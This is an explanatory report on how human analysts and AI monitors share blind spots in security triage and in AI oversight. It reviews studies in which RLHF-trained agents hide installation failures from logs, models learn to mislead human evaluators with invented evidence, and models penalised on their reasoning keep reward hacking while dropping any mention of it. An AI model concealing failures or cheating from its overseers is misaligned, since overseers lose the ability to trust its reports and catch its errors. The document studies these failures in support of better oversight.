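Different models can produce very different queues. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, ran three models on 74,909 real alerts, which fell into 503 patterns. Each model's top 32 patterns consisted almost entirely of alerts that analysts had judged to be threats. Yet two of the models shared no patterns in their top 32, even though they used the same seven features. A company with time to review only 32 patterns would see different threats depending on which model it bought.

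### How the queue becomes training data

An alert that nobody reviews gets no label. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have fled or committed another crime, so a program trained on court records has no outcome to learn from in that case. Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors establish the true diagnosis only in patients they selected for further testing.

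The problem affects evaluation as well as training. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve. Suppose 100 attacks trigger alerts in a year, and the company's analysts review 40 of them and recognise 36. If the monitor flags 34 of those 36, the company will credit it with catching 94% of attacks. If it flags 15 of the other 64, the true figure is 49%. The company can't calculate this, because 60 of the attacks have no label and four have the wrong one.

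Wrong labels matter because many filters learn to imitate analysts. Ndichu and colleagues describe training on analysts' past decisions as a common approach, and *CORTEX* (2025) mentions AACT, a system that imitates analysts' actions to close benign alerts automatically. One of Ghifiardi and Rachman's models learned what normal activity looks like only from alerts that analysts had confirmed as benign, so its training data included any attacks they had closed by mistake.

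Alerting software can also influence analysts. In Ghifiardi and Rachman's data, the category that the software assigned to an alert predicted the analysts' verdict almost perfectly. Given one alert that analysts judged a threat and one they judged benign, the category would rank the threat higher 99.5% of the time. The software and the analysts may both have been right. But the analysts may have followed the category, or, as Ghifiardi and Rachman warn, someone may have adjusted the categories to match analysts' earlier verdicts. The 99.5% figure is puzzling because a regression that used this category and six other features scored only 79.8% on the same measure.

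Retraining doesn't necessarily correct such errors. In a simple example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one type of case and gets outcome data only for those cases. They all turn out well, so retraining pushes the model towards the most extreme version of its rule, and it never learns about the cases it rejected.

An AI that closes alerts by itself can cause the same problem. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes one whose "false positive" verdict closes an alert, perhaps without any human review. Its instructions warn against closing an alert just because a search found no related threats, since the alert may be the only trace of an attacker exploring the network. But if the AI closes an alert about a real attack, the label may never be corrected.

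### A trial with planted errors

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested how an AI agent that classifies suspicious emails affects the people who use it. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. The 167 participants were professional security analysts from outside the company. Each judged 25 emails, drawn from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, and could earn more by being fast and accurate.

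The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted errors, labeling ten malicious emails "not malicious" and five harmless emails "malicious". Each of the ten came with a plausible explanation of the sort the agent gives for harmless emails. Each analyst's queue contained one mislabeled malicious email and one mislabeled harmless email.

Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

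- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order and nothing from the agent.
- The aware group (56) saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it had flagged first. Bono told them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.
- The blind group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but no verdicts, and did not know that an agent had ordered them.

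Analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed 46% of those emails, compared with 17% in the control group. They were less inclined to follow the agent when it wrongly flagged a harmless email. In that case, 54% of the aware group also called the email malicious, but so did 48% of the control group, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The verdicts helped with harmless emails that the agent had correctly cleared. The aware group recognised 86% of them and the control group 65%.

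Each analyst saw only one malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared, so the gap between 46% and 17% comes from about 26 misses in one group and nine in the other. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 46 percentage points. The order of the queue may also have contributed. In the aware group, this email was always among the last 20, and the other 19 were harmless, so it would have been hard to spot even without a misleading verdict. The blind group saw the emails in the same order, so its miss rate would help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdict, but Bono doesn't report it.

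### What deference does to joint misses

The trial's percentages let us calculate how often the agent and an analyst would miss the same email. Suppose the agent misses 20% of malicious emails, a rate Bono describes as close to Microsoft's internal measurements. The first two rows below come from the trial, and the rest are calculations that Bono did not publish.

| | Control group | Analysts who saw the verdict |
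|---|---|---|
| Miss rate on malicious emails the agent flagged | 18% | 12% |
| Miss rate on malicious emails the agent cleared | 17% | 46% |
| Analysts' overall miss rate | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Malicious emails that both miss | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Error correlation | about 0 | 0.35 |

A company that tracked only its analysts' accuracy would notice almost no change, even though joint misses nearly tripled. A better agent could make this increase even harder to notice. If the agent missed only 5% of malicious emails, showing analysts its verdicts would reduce their overall miss rate from 18% to about 14%, but joint misses would still rise from 0.9% to 2.3%.

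The analysts didn't become much worse at telling malicious emails from harmless ones. Signal detection theory measures that ability separately from a person's willingness to flag things:

d′ = z(share of malicious emails flagged) − z(share of harmless emails flagged)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Among emails that the agent cleared, the control group flagged 83% of the malicious ones and 35% of the harmless ones, for a d′ of 1.34. The aware group flagged 54% and 14%, for a d′ of 1.18. So the groups differed mostly in how much evidence they wanted before contradicting the agent. Some extra caution was reasonable, because only one in 20 of the emails it cleared was malicious, as Bono had told the analysts. A company that asked analysts for a suspicion score instead of a yes or no might recover some of what they noticed but didn't act on.

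### Close the benign cases, or hide the verdict

Bono concludes that the agent should close the emails it judges harmless, as Microsoft's product already does, and leave analysts to review the rest. Analysts mostly agree with its "not malicious" verdicts anyway, so reviewing those emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection. The agent was perfectly accurate on the original emails, and with this arrangement analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, mostly because they had fewer emails to read.

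The same result supports the opposite response of hiding the agent's verdict until analysts have committed to their own. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, roughly the proportion in Bono's sample. An agent that misses 20% of the malicious emails and flags 5% of the harmless ones will clear 860 emails, including 24 malicious ones. At the trial's rates, analysts would find 20 of those 24 without seeing the verdicts, but only 13 if they saw them. Without the verdicts, however, they would also flag 293 harmless emails, compared with 117 with them.

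Hiding the verdict therefore catches seven more attacks but adds 176 false alarms and some reading time. That could be worthwhile for a bank's payments team but not for a small firm with one analyst. Whether it is worthwhile also depends on the agent's true miss rate. Bono's original sample is too small to pin that down, because an agent that misses 20% of attacks would still catch all 11 malicious emails in it about 9% of the time.

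The choice also affects what the agent can learn later. If it closes the 24 malicious emails itself, no analyst will label them. If analysts review them and see its verdicts, they will label about 11 of them harmless, and training on those labels would reinforce the agent's mistakes. If the verdicts are hidden, analysts will label about four of them harmless. A company that lets the agent close most emails could still get some labels the agent hasn't influenced by having analysts judge a small random sample without seeing its verdicts.

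### Review that can only dismiss

Human analysts who see only what the machine flags can dismiss its alerts but can't catch anything it missed. To add detections, they also need to see what it cleared.

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, simulated a system of the first kind. Three automated detectors together flagged 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts reviewed some of the flagged events, confirming 90% of the attacks and 5% of the false alarms. The system acted automatically on flagged events they didn't review. Raising the share of flagged events reviewed from 12% to 100% reduced the share of harmless events that led to action from 12.6% to 0.7%. It also reduced the share of attacks that led to action from 97.1% to 88.5%, because analysts dismissed some real ones.

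This loss follows from the simulation's design, because any reviewer who sometimes dismisses a real attack and can't add a missed one will lower detection. The simulation's figures are illustrative and don't come from a real centre. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that they treat every unreviewed alert as successfully handled, which makes automation look better than it should. If analysts could also examine the 1.6% of attacks that the detectors missed, and caught 90% of those, a rule that acted on any flag from a detector or an analyst would catch 99.8% of attacks.

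Correlation also has the opposite effect when review can only dismiss. An attack then gets through if either the monitor or the analyst misses it, so

share that gets through = p₁ + p₂ − joint-miss rate

With the running example's miss rates of 10% and 20%, 28% of attacks get through if the errors are uncorrelated and 24.4% if their correlation is 0.3. An analyst whose blind spots differ from the monitor's is valuable only if the analyst can raise an alarm that the monitor didn't.

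The next table applies this to the phishing trial, under the same assumption that the agent misses 20% of malicious emails and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

| Who decides | Malicious emails that get through | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 20% | 5% |
| Control-group analyst alone | 17.8% | 36% |
| Agent clears emails, analyst can dismiss the rest | 29.6% | 3% |
| Either can flag, analyst sees the verdict | 9.2% | 18% |
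| Either can flag, analyst doesn't see the verdict | 3.4% | 38% |

The third row is the arrangement Bono recommends. In the trial's own results for an agent of this accuracy, the arrangement caught 70% of malicious emails, while the control group caught 79%. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimates a statistically insignificant loss of four percentage points and concludes that the arrangement doesn't reduce protection. The trial was too small to firmly support that conclusion. The arrangement makes sense for saving time and reducing false alarms, but the company shouldn't rely on the analyst to catch attacks the agent misses.

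### Analysts who overrule the machine

People don't always follow AI as readily as the phishing trial suggests. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an AI companion they built for a university's security operations centre, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. The companion gathers evidence about an alert and drafts a report. Six experienced analysts chose to use it on 108 alerts between April and July 2026. They kept at least some of its text in 98 cases but agreed with its verdict in 72.

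They also caught real mistakes. In one case, the companion reported malware on a computer because the alert's background notes mentioned it, although nothing linked the malware to that computer. In another, the companion invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst found this out by asking where the address had come from.

These corrections are less reassuring about missed attacks. In all seven cases of outright disagreement, the companion had called the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. Analysts raised two of its "uncertain" verdicts to malicious but, judging by the published counts, accepted all 38 of its benign ones. Those may all have been correct, but nobody checked independently. The study therefore shows that analysts can reject false alarms, but not that they would catch an attack the companion had cleared.

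The analysts' caution might also fade. They were using an experimental tool at their own risk, and managers had restricted it to experienced staff. Use increased sharply after the companion began attaching screenshots of the systems it had searched. Its language model produced only text, so it could not have made the screenshots up. In the last week, analysts used the companion on 65% of alerts, and one told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Screenshots help analysts to check what the companion found, but not to notice a log it never opened.

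Expertise and motivation probably matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, with four that did not. The four that found none all involved experts doing tasks like those in their jobs. Other studies with experts and realistic tasks found much weaker bias than studies of crowd workers, who are often paid to finish quickly and have no stake in the result. Bono's trial fits this explanation less well, since it gave professional analysts a realistic task and paid them for accuracy as well as speed. However, they were judging another company's emails, and a missed attack would not have harmed them.

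Military training may reduce the bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 US Army cadets at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, most received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change it. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials.

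These rates can't be compared directly with the 46% in the phishing trial, partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public would follow the AI's advice when it was wrong. Committing to an answer first may have helped both groups resist it. But the experiment tested only whether people act on bad advice. It didn't test whether they fail to act because a machine raised no alarm, which is the error that lets an attack through unnoticed.

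### How long vigilance lasts

A passing software test can reassure people much as a "not malicious" verdict can. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, which were defects that passed the automatic checks. In 34 of the 43 cases they did not fix, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

Participants did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, sometimes by asking the same agent to check its own work. But only 35 cases included checks that were aimed at the task's requirements and produced evidence that could reveal the defect. Participants who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who did not. Better programmers found more defects, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

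A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, though not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task on which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If vigilance does fade this quickly, it is a poor defence in a centre where one alert in 10,000 is real, because almost every attack will arrive after a long run of harmless alerts.

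## What happens when AI learns from a partial human view

A monitor trained on analysts' verdicts can learn their mistakes. A monitored agent rewarded for human approval may also learn to do things that people approve of only because they can't see them properly.

Many developers train AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one. A second AI, called the reward model, learns from these choices to predict how people would rate any output, and the developer trains the assistant to earn high scores from it. Like a monitor, the reward model judges an AI's work in place of a person.

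### How good a session looks

Earlier theory assumed that the people giving feedback could see everything relevant, but often they can't. For instance, ChatGPT users rate answers without seeing the web pages it read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF teaches an AI when the people giving feedback see only part of what happened.

Let s be everything that happens in a session, and let the true return, G(s), be how good the session is by the evaluator's own standards. The evaluator sees only an observation, O(s), such as a log. Many different sessions might produce that log, and B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability the evaluator gives to each possible session s′. The session then appears to be worth

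A(s) = sum over s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

The evaluator prefers session s to session t with a probability that depends on how much better s appears:

1 / (1 + e^(−β(A(s) − A(t))))

Here β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better-looking session. With enough comparisons, the reward model can recover A up to an added constant, which doesn't change which behaviour scores highest. RLHF therefore trains the AI to maximise A. This is the right goal if the evaluator sees everything, because A then equals G, but otherwise A can differ from G.

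An analyst who sees only the configuration log will therefore give a theft and a legitimate off-site backup the same rating. A reward model trained on those ratings will do the same, even if its developer collects millions of them.

### Looking better and proving too much

Lang and colleagues distinguish two errors in how a session appears. Its overestimation error is A − G if it looks better than it is, its underestimation error is G − A if it looks worse, and each is zero otherwise. They average both errors over an agent's sessions and compare the agent with one that behaves as well as possible by the evaluator's true standards.

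An agent shows *deceptive inflation* if it increases the average overestimation and looks better than the ideal agent. It shows *overjustification* if it reduces the average underestimation but does worse in reality. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan, but spends the whole hour explaining. The advisor learns more about the work, but the student gets no advice.

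Their theorem covers cases where each course of events always produces the same observation. If RLHF then prefers an agent that isn't truly the best, and wouldn't have been equally satisfied with the ideal one, the preferred agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any agent,

average A − average G = average overestimation − average underestimation

The preferred agent has a higher average A and a lower average G than the ideal agent, so its left side is larger. Its right side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation with a better appearance is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a worse result is overjustification.

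Neither definition mentions intent. An agent can show deceptive inflation without any plan to deceive, simply because training reinforced whatever looked good.

### An installation that may fail silently

In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. The user gains 1 point from the driver and another 10 if CUDA installs successfully, but loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails. The agent can switch off error messages during the installation, and the user loses a further point if this hides a failure. A successful installation appears in the log whether or not the messages are switched off.

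Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. If only the driver appears in the log, the user thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there or that it hid a failure. A failure that appears in the log gives a total of −4. Hiding it lowers the actual total to −5 but raises the user's estimate to −2, the average of 1 (the agent stopped) and −5 (it hid a failure).

The table gives averages for the agent's three sensible strategies. In the last two columns, the installation succeeds 10% of the time and the user is 90% sure that a log mentioning only the driver conceals a failure.

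| Strategy | True return, even odds | Apparent return, even odds | True return, poor odds | Apparent return, poor odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log any failure | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide any failure | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

At even odds, an agent that logs failures would serve the user best, but RLHF selects the one that hides them from the log, which is deceptive inflation. For RLHF to select the agent that logs failures, the user would have to be more than 83% sure that such a log conceals a failure. In general, the threshold is 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding a failure.

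More suspicion doesn't always help. When the next installation will probably fail, the agent should stop after installing the driver. But stopping looks like a hidden failure to this suspicious user, so RLHF selects an agent that attempts the installation anyway and logs everything, mainly to prove that it has nothing to hide, which is called overjustification. When the chance of success is below one in three, no level of suspicion makes RLHF select an agent that stops. Hiding failures always looks better to the user than stopping, because it sometimes leads to a visible success and otherwise leaves the same log.

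A company that tells its analysts to distrust sparse logs could have the same problem. Its agents might learn to produce long logs that make each session easier to justify but leave the analysts less time for the other sessions.

### When feedback can recover the true goal

Part of the problem is that ordinary RLHF assumes the evaluator sees everything. A developer who knew exactly what the evaluator believes after each observation could look for a return function that explains the feedback. Lang and colleagues prove that this identifies the true return function only up to an *ambiguity*. Two return functions produce identical feedback if, for every observation, they have the same average value under the evaluator's beliefs, apart from an added constant.

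The CUDA example contains such an ambiguity. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If the user thinks the two cases are equally likely, feedback reveals only that they are worth 10 points on average. Each could be worth 10, or a success with error messages off could be worth 110 and an ordinary one −90. An agent trained on the second interpretation would always switch off error messages, and more feedback of this kind would not correct it.

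In a similar example, the developer can resolve the ambiguity about value. An agent installs the programming language Python and then, optionally, a package called NumPy, whose default settings record only errors. A log that mentions only Python could mean that NumPy installed quietly or that the agent never tried to install it. But a session's value is the sum of the values of its steps, and the developer can learn from other, unambiguous logs what installing Python and stopping is worth. The developer can subtract that from the average for the ambiguous log to work out the value of the quiet installation.

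In four tests with a simulated user, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version given the user's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the goal was still ambiguous. They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors about the user's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred goal. But nobody has a list of a real analyst's beliefs about every possible log, and those beliefs differ between analysts.

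Lang and colleagues mention that the developer could instead pay for full evidence in some sessions. At even odds in the CUDA example, an agent that hides failures would average 4.5 points in ordinary sessions and 3 in fully inspected ones, while an honest agent would average 3.5 in both. If the agent can't tell which sessions the developer will inspect, an honest agent earns more only if the developer inspects over two-thirds of them. If a hidden failure lost the user 4 extra points instead of 1, inspecting one session in nine would be enough.

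### The diamond and the camera

The same problem arises for an AI whose job is to report what happened. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced it with a thought experiment in which an AI operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the forecast footage, and the AI carries out the plan whose footage they would like best. Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow, and some replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

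To forecast footage from a camera it has tampered with, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a *reporter*, an added part that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They contrast a *direct translator*, which training might produce and which turns the predictor's information into an answer in human terms, with a *human simulator*, which training might produce instead and which answers with what a person would believe after watching the footage. If a thief has taken the diamond and the camera shows a convincing image of it, the direct translator says it is gone, but the human simulator says it is safe.

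The company can't tell which of these two kinds of monitor is better by checking how often each agrees with its analysts. Suppose the analysts recognised 80 of 100 past thefts. A monitor that imitates them perfectly agrees with all 100 verdicts, while one that recognises every theft agrees with only 80, so it looks worse. But if either the analysts or the monitor can raise an alarm, the accurate monitor catches all 20 thefts the analysts missed, and the imitator catches none of them.

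Removing the analysts' mistakes from the data leaves only labels that both monitors match, so training can't select between them based on accuracy. The monitors differ only on events that people get wrong, and human labels for those events are either wrong or missing.

A comment on *ARC's first technical report*, which announced this work, describes the vault as a problem of partial observability, which Lang and colleagues also study. In the vault problem, though, the predictor is supposed to have information that people lack. A monitor that reads only the configuration log has no such information for a direct translator to extract, but the agent that redirected the backups might.

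### Proposed answers and counterexamples

More cameras would make tampering harder, but a capable enough AI might find a plan that fools them all. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are a sensible precaution, but they consider it dangerous to depend on adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

Another idea is to train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones. This could work, but a human simulator would also answer every easy question correctly, so the training may not produce an honest reporter.

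The trainers could also give people AI assistance to help them label harder cases. The reporter might then learn to simulate a person with an assistant. Its answers would be better, but it would still fail wherever the assisted person is wrong. Christiano and colleagues worry that training can give an AI kinds of understanding that people couldn't reach through scientific inquiry with similar computing resources.

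A penalty for complicated reporters might favour the direct translator if translation is simple. For example, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, so the reporter would only have to find the diamond. If the predictor represents the world in a much stranger way, imitating a person watching a video could be simpler than translating.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to compare two worlds with identical footage, one with the diamond safe and the other with it stolen. A human simulator must give the same answers in both, so the trainers reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn this reward by responding to an irrelevant hidden fact, such as the temperature of a wire. To rule that out, the trainers need to know which answer is correct in each world.

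The company knows the answer for thefts it stages itself, but not for thefts nobody there would think to stage. Christiano and colleagues looked for the worst case, so their counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not how often it would.

### What a stronger model copies from a weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how far a capable model copies a less capable supervisor. A small model stood in for the human. The researchers trained it on correct answers, used it to label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They compared the result with the same strong model trained on correct answers:

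share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75%, and the same model trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half on language tasks when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. The share rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded the student for confident predictions, which let it disagree with the supervisor. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones.

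Much depends on how consistent the errors are. Suppose the company's records contain 1,000 thefts during maintenance windows, and a monitor can recognise them as one kind of event. If analysts wrongly cleared 200 of them, a monitor that learns the most common verdict will flag all 1,000 and outperform the analysts. If analysts cleared 800, it will clear all 1,000, including the 200 that analysts caught. Burns and colleagues point out that a weak supervisor's errors depend on the example, which makes them harder to overcome than random noise.

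Burns and colleagues got poor results for reward modelling, where the strong model learned to predict which answers people prefer. This is worrying because RLHF relies on the reward model to convey human judgement. They also warn that imitation of the small model's errors may have been unusually easy to avoid in their experiments, because a strong model may not be good at predicting those errors. Future models will probably be very good at predicting people, including their mistakes.

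Later theory supports the concern about the teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors that depend mainly on the weak model and the training objective. If the student trains on weak labels for too long, it starts to fit their mistakes.

### More approval without more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this problem with human evaluators. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the outputs. Readers had three minutes and programmers had ten. For the question-answering task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar answers and the other on users' general preferences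 between chatbots. RLHF barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but it changed people's judgements considerably.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
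| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for. Some programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but were still wrong.

The programming reward helps explain how a shared blind spot could arise. A pilot study had found that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward correlated with evaluators' judgements at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. As the model learned to pass the automatic check, it also learned to satisfy people who checked programs the same way.

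The evaluators had the passages and could run the programs, so they lacked time more than evidence. Longer deadlines might have reduced their mistakes. The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters. Lang and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment as evidence of the deceptive inflation their theory predicts.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance in their study. A company that tests its monitors only on deliberate sabotage could therefore overestimate how well they detect misleading work produced by ordinary training.

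### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Many monitors read an AI's written reasoning, so what the AI learns to write there determines what they can catch. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI study from March 2025, found that GPT-4o could detect cheating on programming tasks by reading a more capable model's reasoning. Adding this monitor to the training reward improved behaviour at first. With more training, the model kept cheating but learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning.

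*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar effect at Google, where a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent during this small training run, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

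If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A person and a monitor that both relied on the model to mention its shortcuts would have missed all 46. The number it did mention fell from about 89 to 80, so someone counting only those would have thought the model was improving.

In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though both runs were small and neither produced a public model. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

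Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a 2026 reproduction of earlier experiments with open models, used a common penalty that keeps a model's output close to what it wrote before training. The model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt. The company should therefore compare the reasoning with evidence of what the agent did.

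### Critics and debates when the judge lacks evidence

A judge who can't see the evidence might do better with help from AI systems that can. In a debate, two of these systems argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. A tool confirmed whether the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same year that debate helped AI judges that couldn't see the text, but had mixed results on tasks where the judge had all the information.

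These results are encouraging, but they come from cases where the missing evidence existed and the debaters could give the judge pieces of it to check. In the running case, there is no storage log to quote. One debater can claim that the backups went to an approved store and the other that they went to a thief, and both could say the same things whichever was true. The judge faces the same limit as any other reader of the configuration log. A debate would help if one side could name something the judge can check, such as the owner of the storage account.

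AI critics have the same limitation. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had model-written critiques. They also had the original text, so the critic only had to direct their attention to the flaws. A critic couldn't direct an analyst to an attack that left no trace in the log.

Recent theory has focused on arguments that are too complicated to check. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate meant to stop a dishonest debater from winning with an argument whose flaw is too hard to find in practice. Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The method breaks a large question into smaller ones and relies on human judgement for the smallest. If one of those is a question of fact, such as where the backups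 went, someone still has to investigate it.

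## Do people and AI systems make the same mistakes?

Analysts and monitors can fail together because one follows or learned from the other. They might also make the same mistakes without either influencing the other. To test this, researchers have to give people and models the same cases, which they have rarely done with security work. The phishing trial can't answer the question because Bono planted the agent's errors. The most direct comparison of people and models uses photographs.

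### Real and fabricated evidence

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested whether people and AI models can spot fabricated photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. The researchers collected 200 real photographs, had an AI model describe each one, and gave the descriptions to six image generators, which produced 1,200 fakes. Each of 136 people without forensic training judged ten real and ten fake images. Four AI models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL) judged all 1,400 images.

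People recognised 65% of the fakes but also rejected 36% of the real photographs as fake. The models recognised between 32% and 58% of the fakes and never rejected a real photograph. Correctness on each image had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.84 between models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model.

All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, compared with 9.9% expected if their errors were independent. Gemini 3 Flash missed 42% in total, so the other three models caught few of the fakes it missed. People did better at catching the models' mistakes. On 18.8% of images, most people were right and most of the models were wrong, while the reverse was true on 10.4%. Both groups were wrong on 15.2%.

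Tan and colleagues conclude that people and models make largely different mistakes, and some of the reasons people gave for their answers are consistent with this. One fake showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. A participant rejected it, reasoning that nobody would serve the two together, but all four models confidently called it real.

### How different the mistakes really are

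The low correlation between people and models is partly noise. People gave only 1,308 definite verdicts on the 1,200 fakes, so the human result for an image was often one person's answer, and another person might have answered differently. If two people's verdicts on the same image have correlation c, this noise multiplies the correlation between one person and a model by √c. Tan and colleagues don't report c. If it were 0.25, a measured correlation of 0.3 would imply an underlying one of 0.6, not far below the range of correlations between models. If it were 0.5, the underlying correlation would be 0.42. Noise barely shrinks the correlations between models, because the researchers used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time.

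The measured figure is the right one for a company estimating how often one analyst and one monitor will miss the same event, because an analyst's lucky catch still stops an attack. The underlying figure is a better guide to whether people in general share the model's blind spots.

Some generators also produced much more convincing images than others. The last column below is based on the assumption that, among images from the same generator, whether a person misses an image is unrelated to whether Gemini 3 Flash misses it.

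| Image generator | Fakes people caught | Fakes Gemini 3 Flash caught | Fakes both would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93% | 100% | 0% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83% | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 62% | 70% | 11% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 53% | 28% | 34% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 49% | 14% | 44% |

These differences explain much of the overlap between the models' misses. Even if the misses were unrelated within each generator's images, all four models would still miss about 29% of the fakes, which accounts for two-thirds of the gap between 9.9% and 38.8%. This is the effect of varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. The same differences would produce a correlation of 0.24 to 0.29 between people and models on the fakes, so they could explain most of that relation too. The study found little sign that people and models struggle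 with the same images within one generator's output, but it had so few human verdicts per image that it could easily have missed such a pattern.

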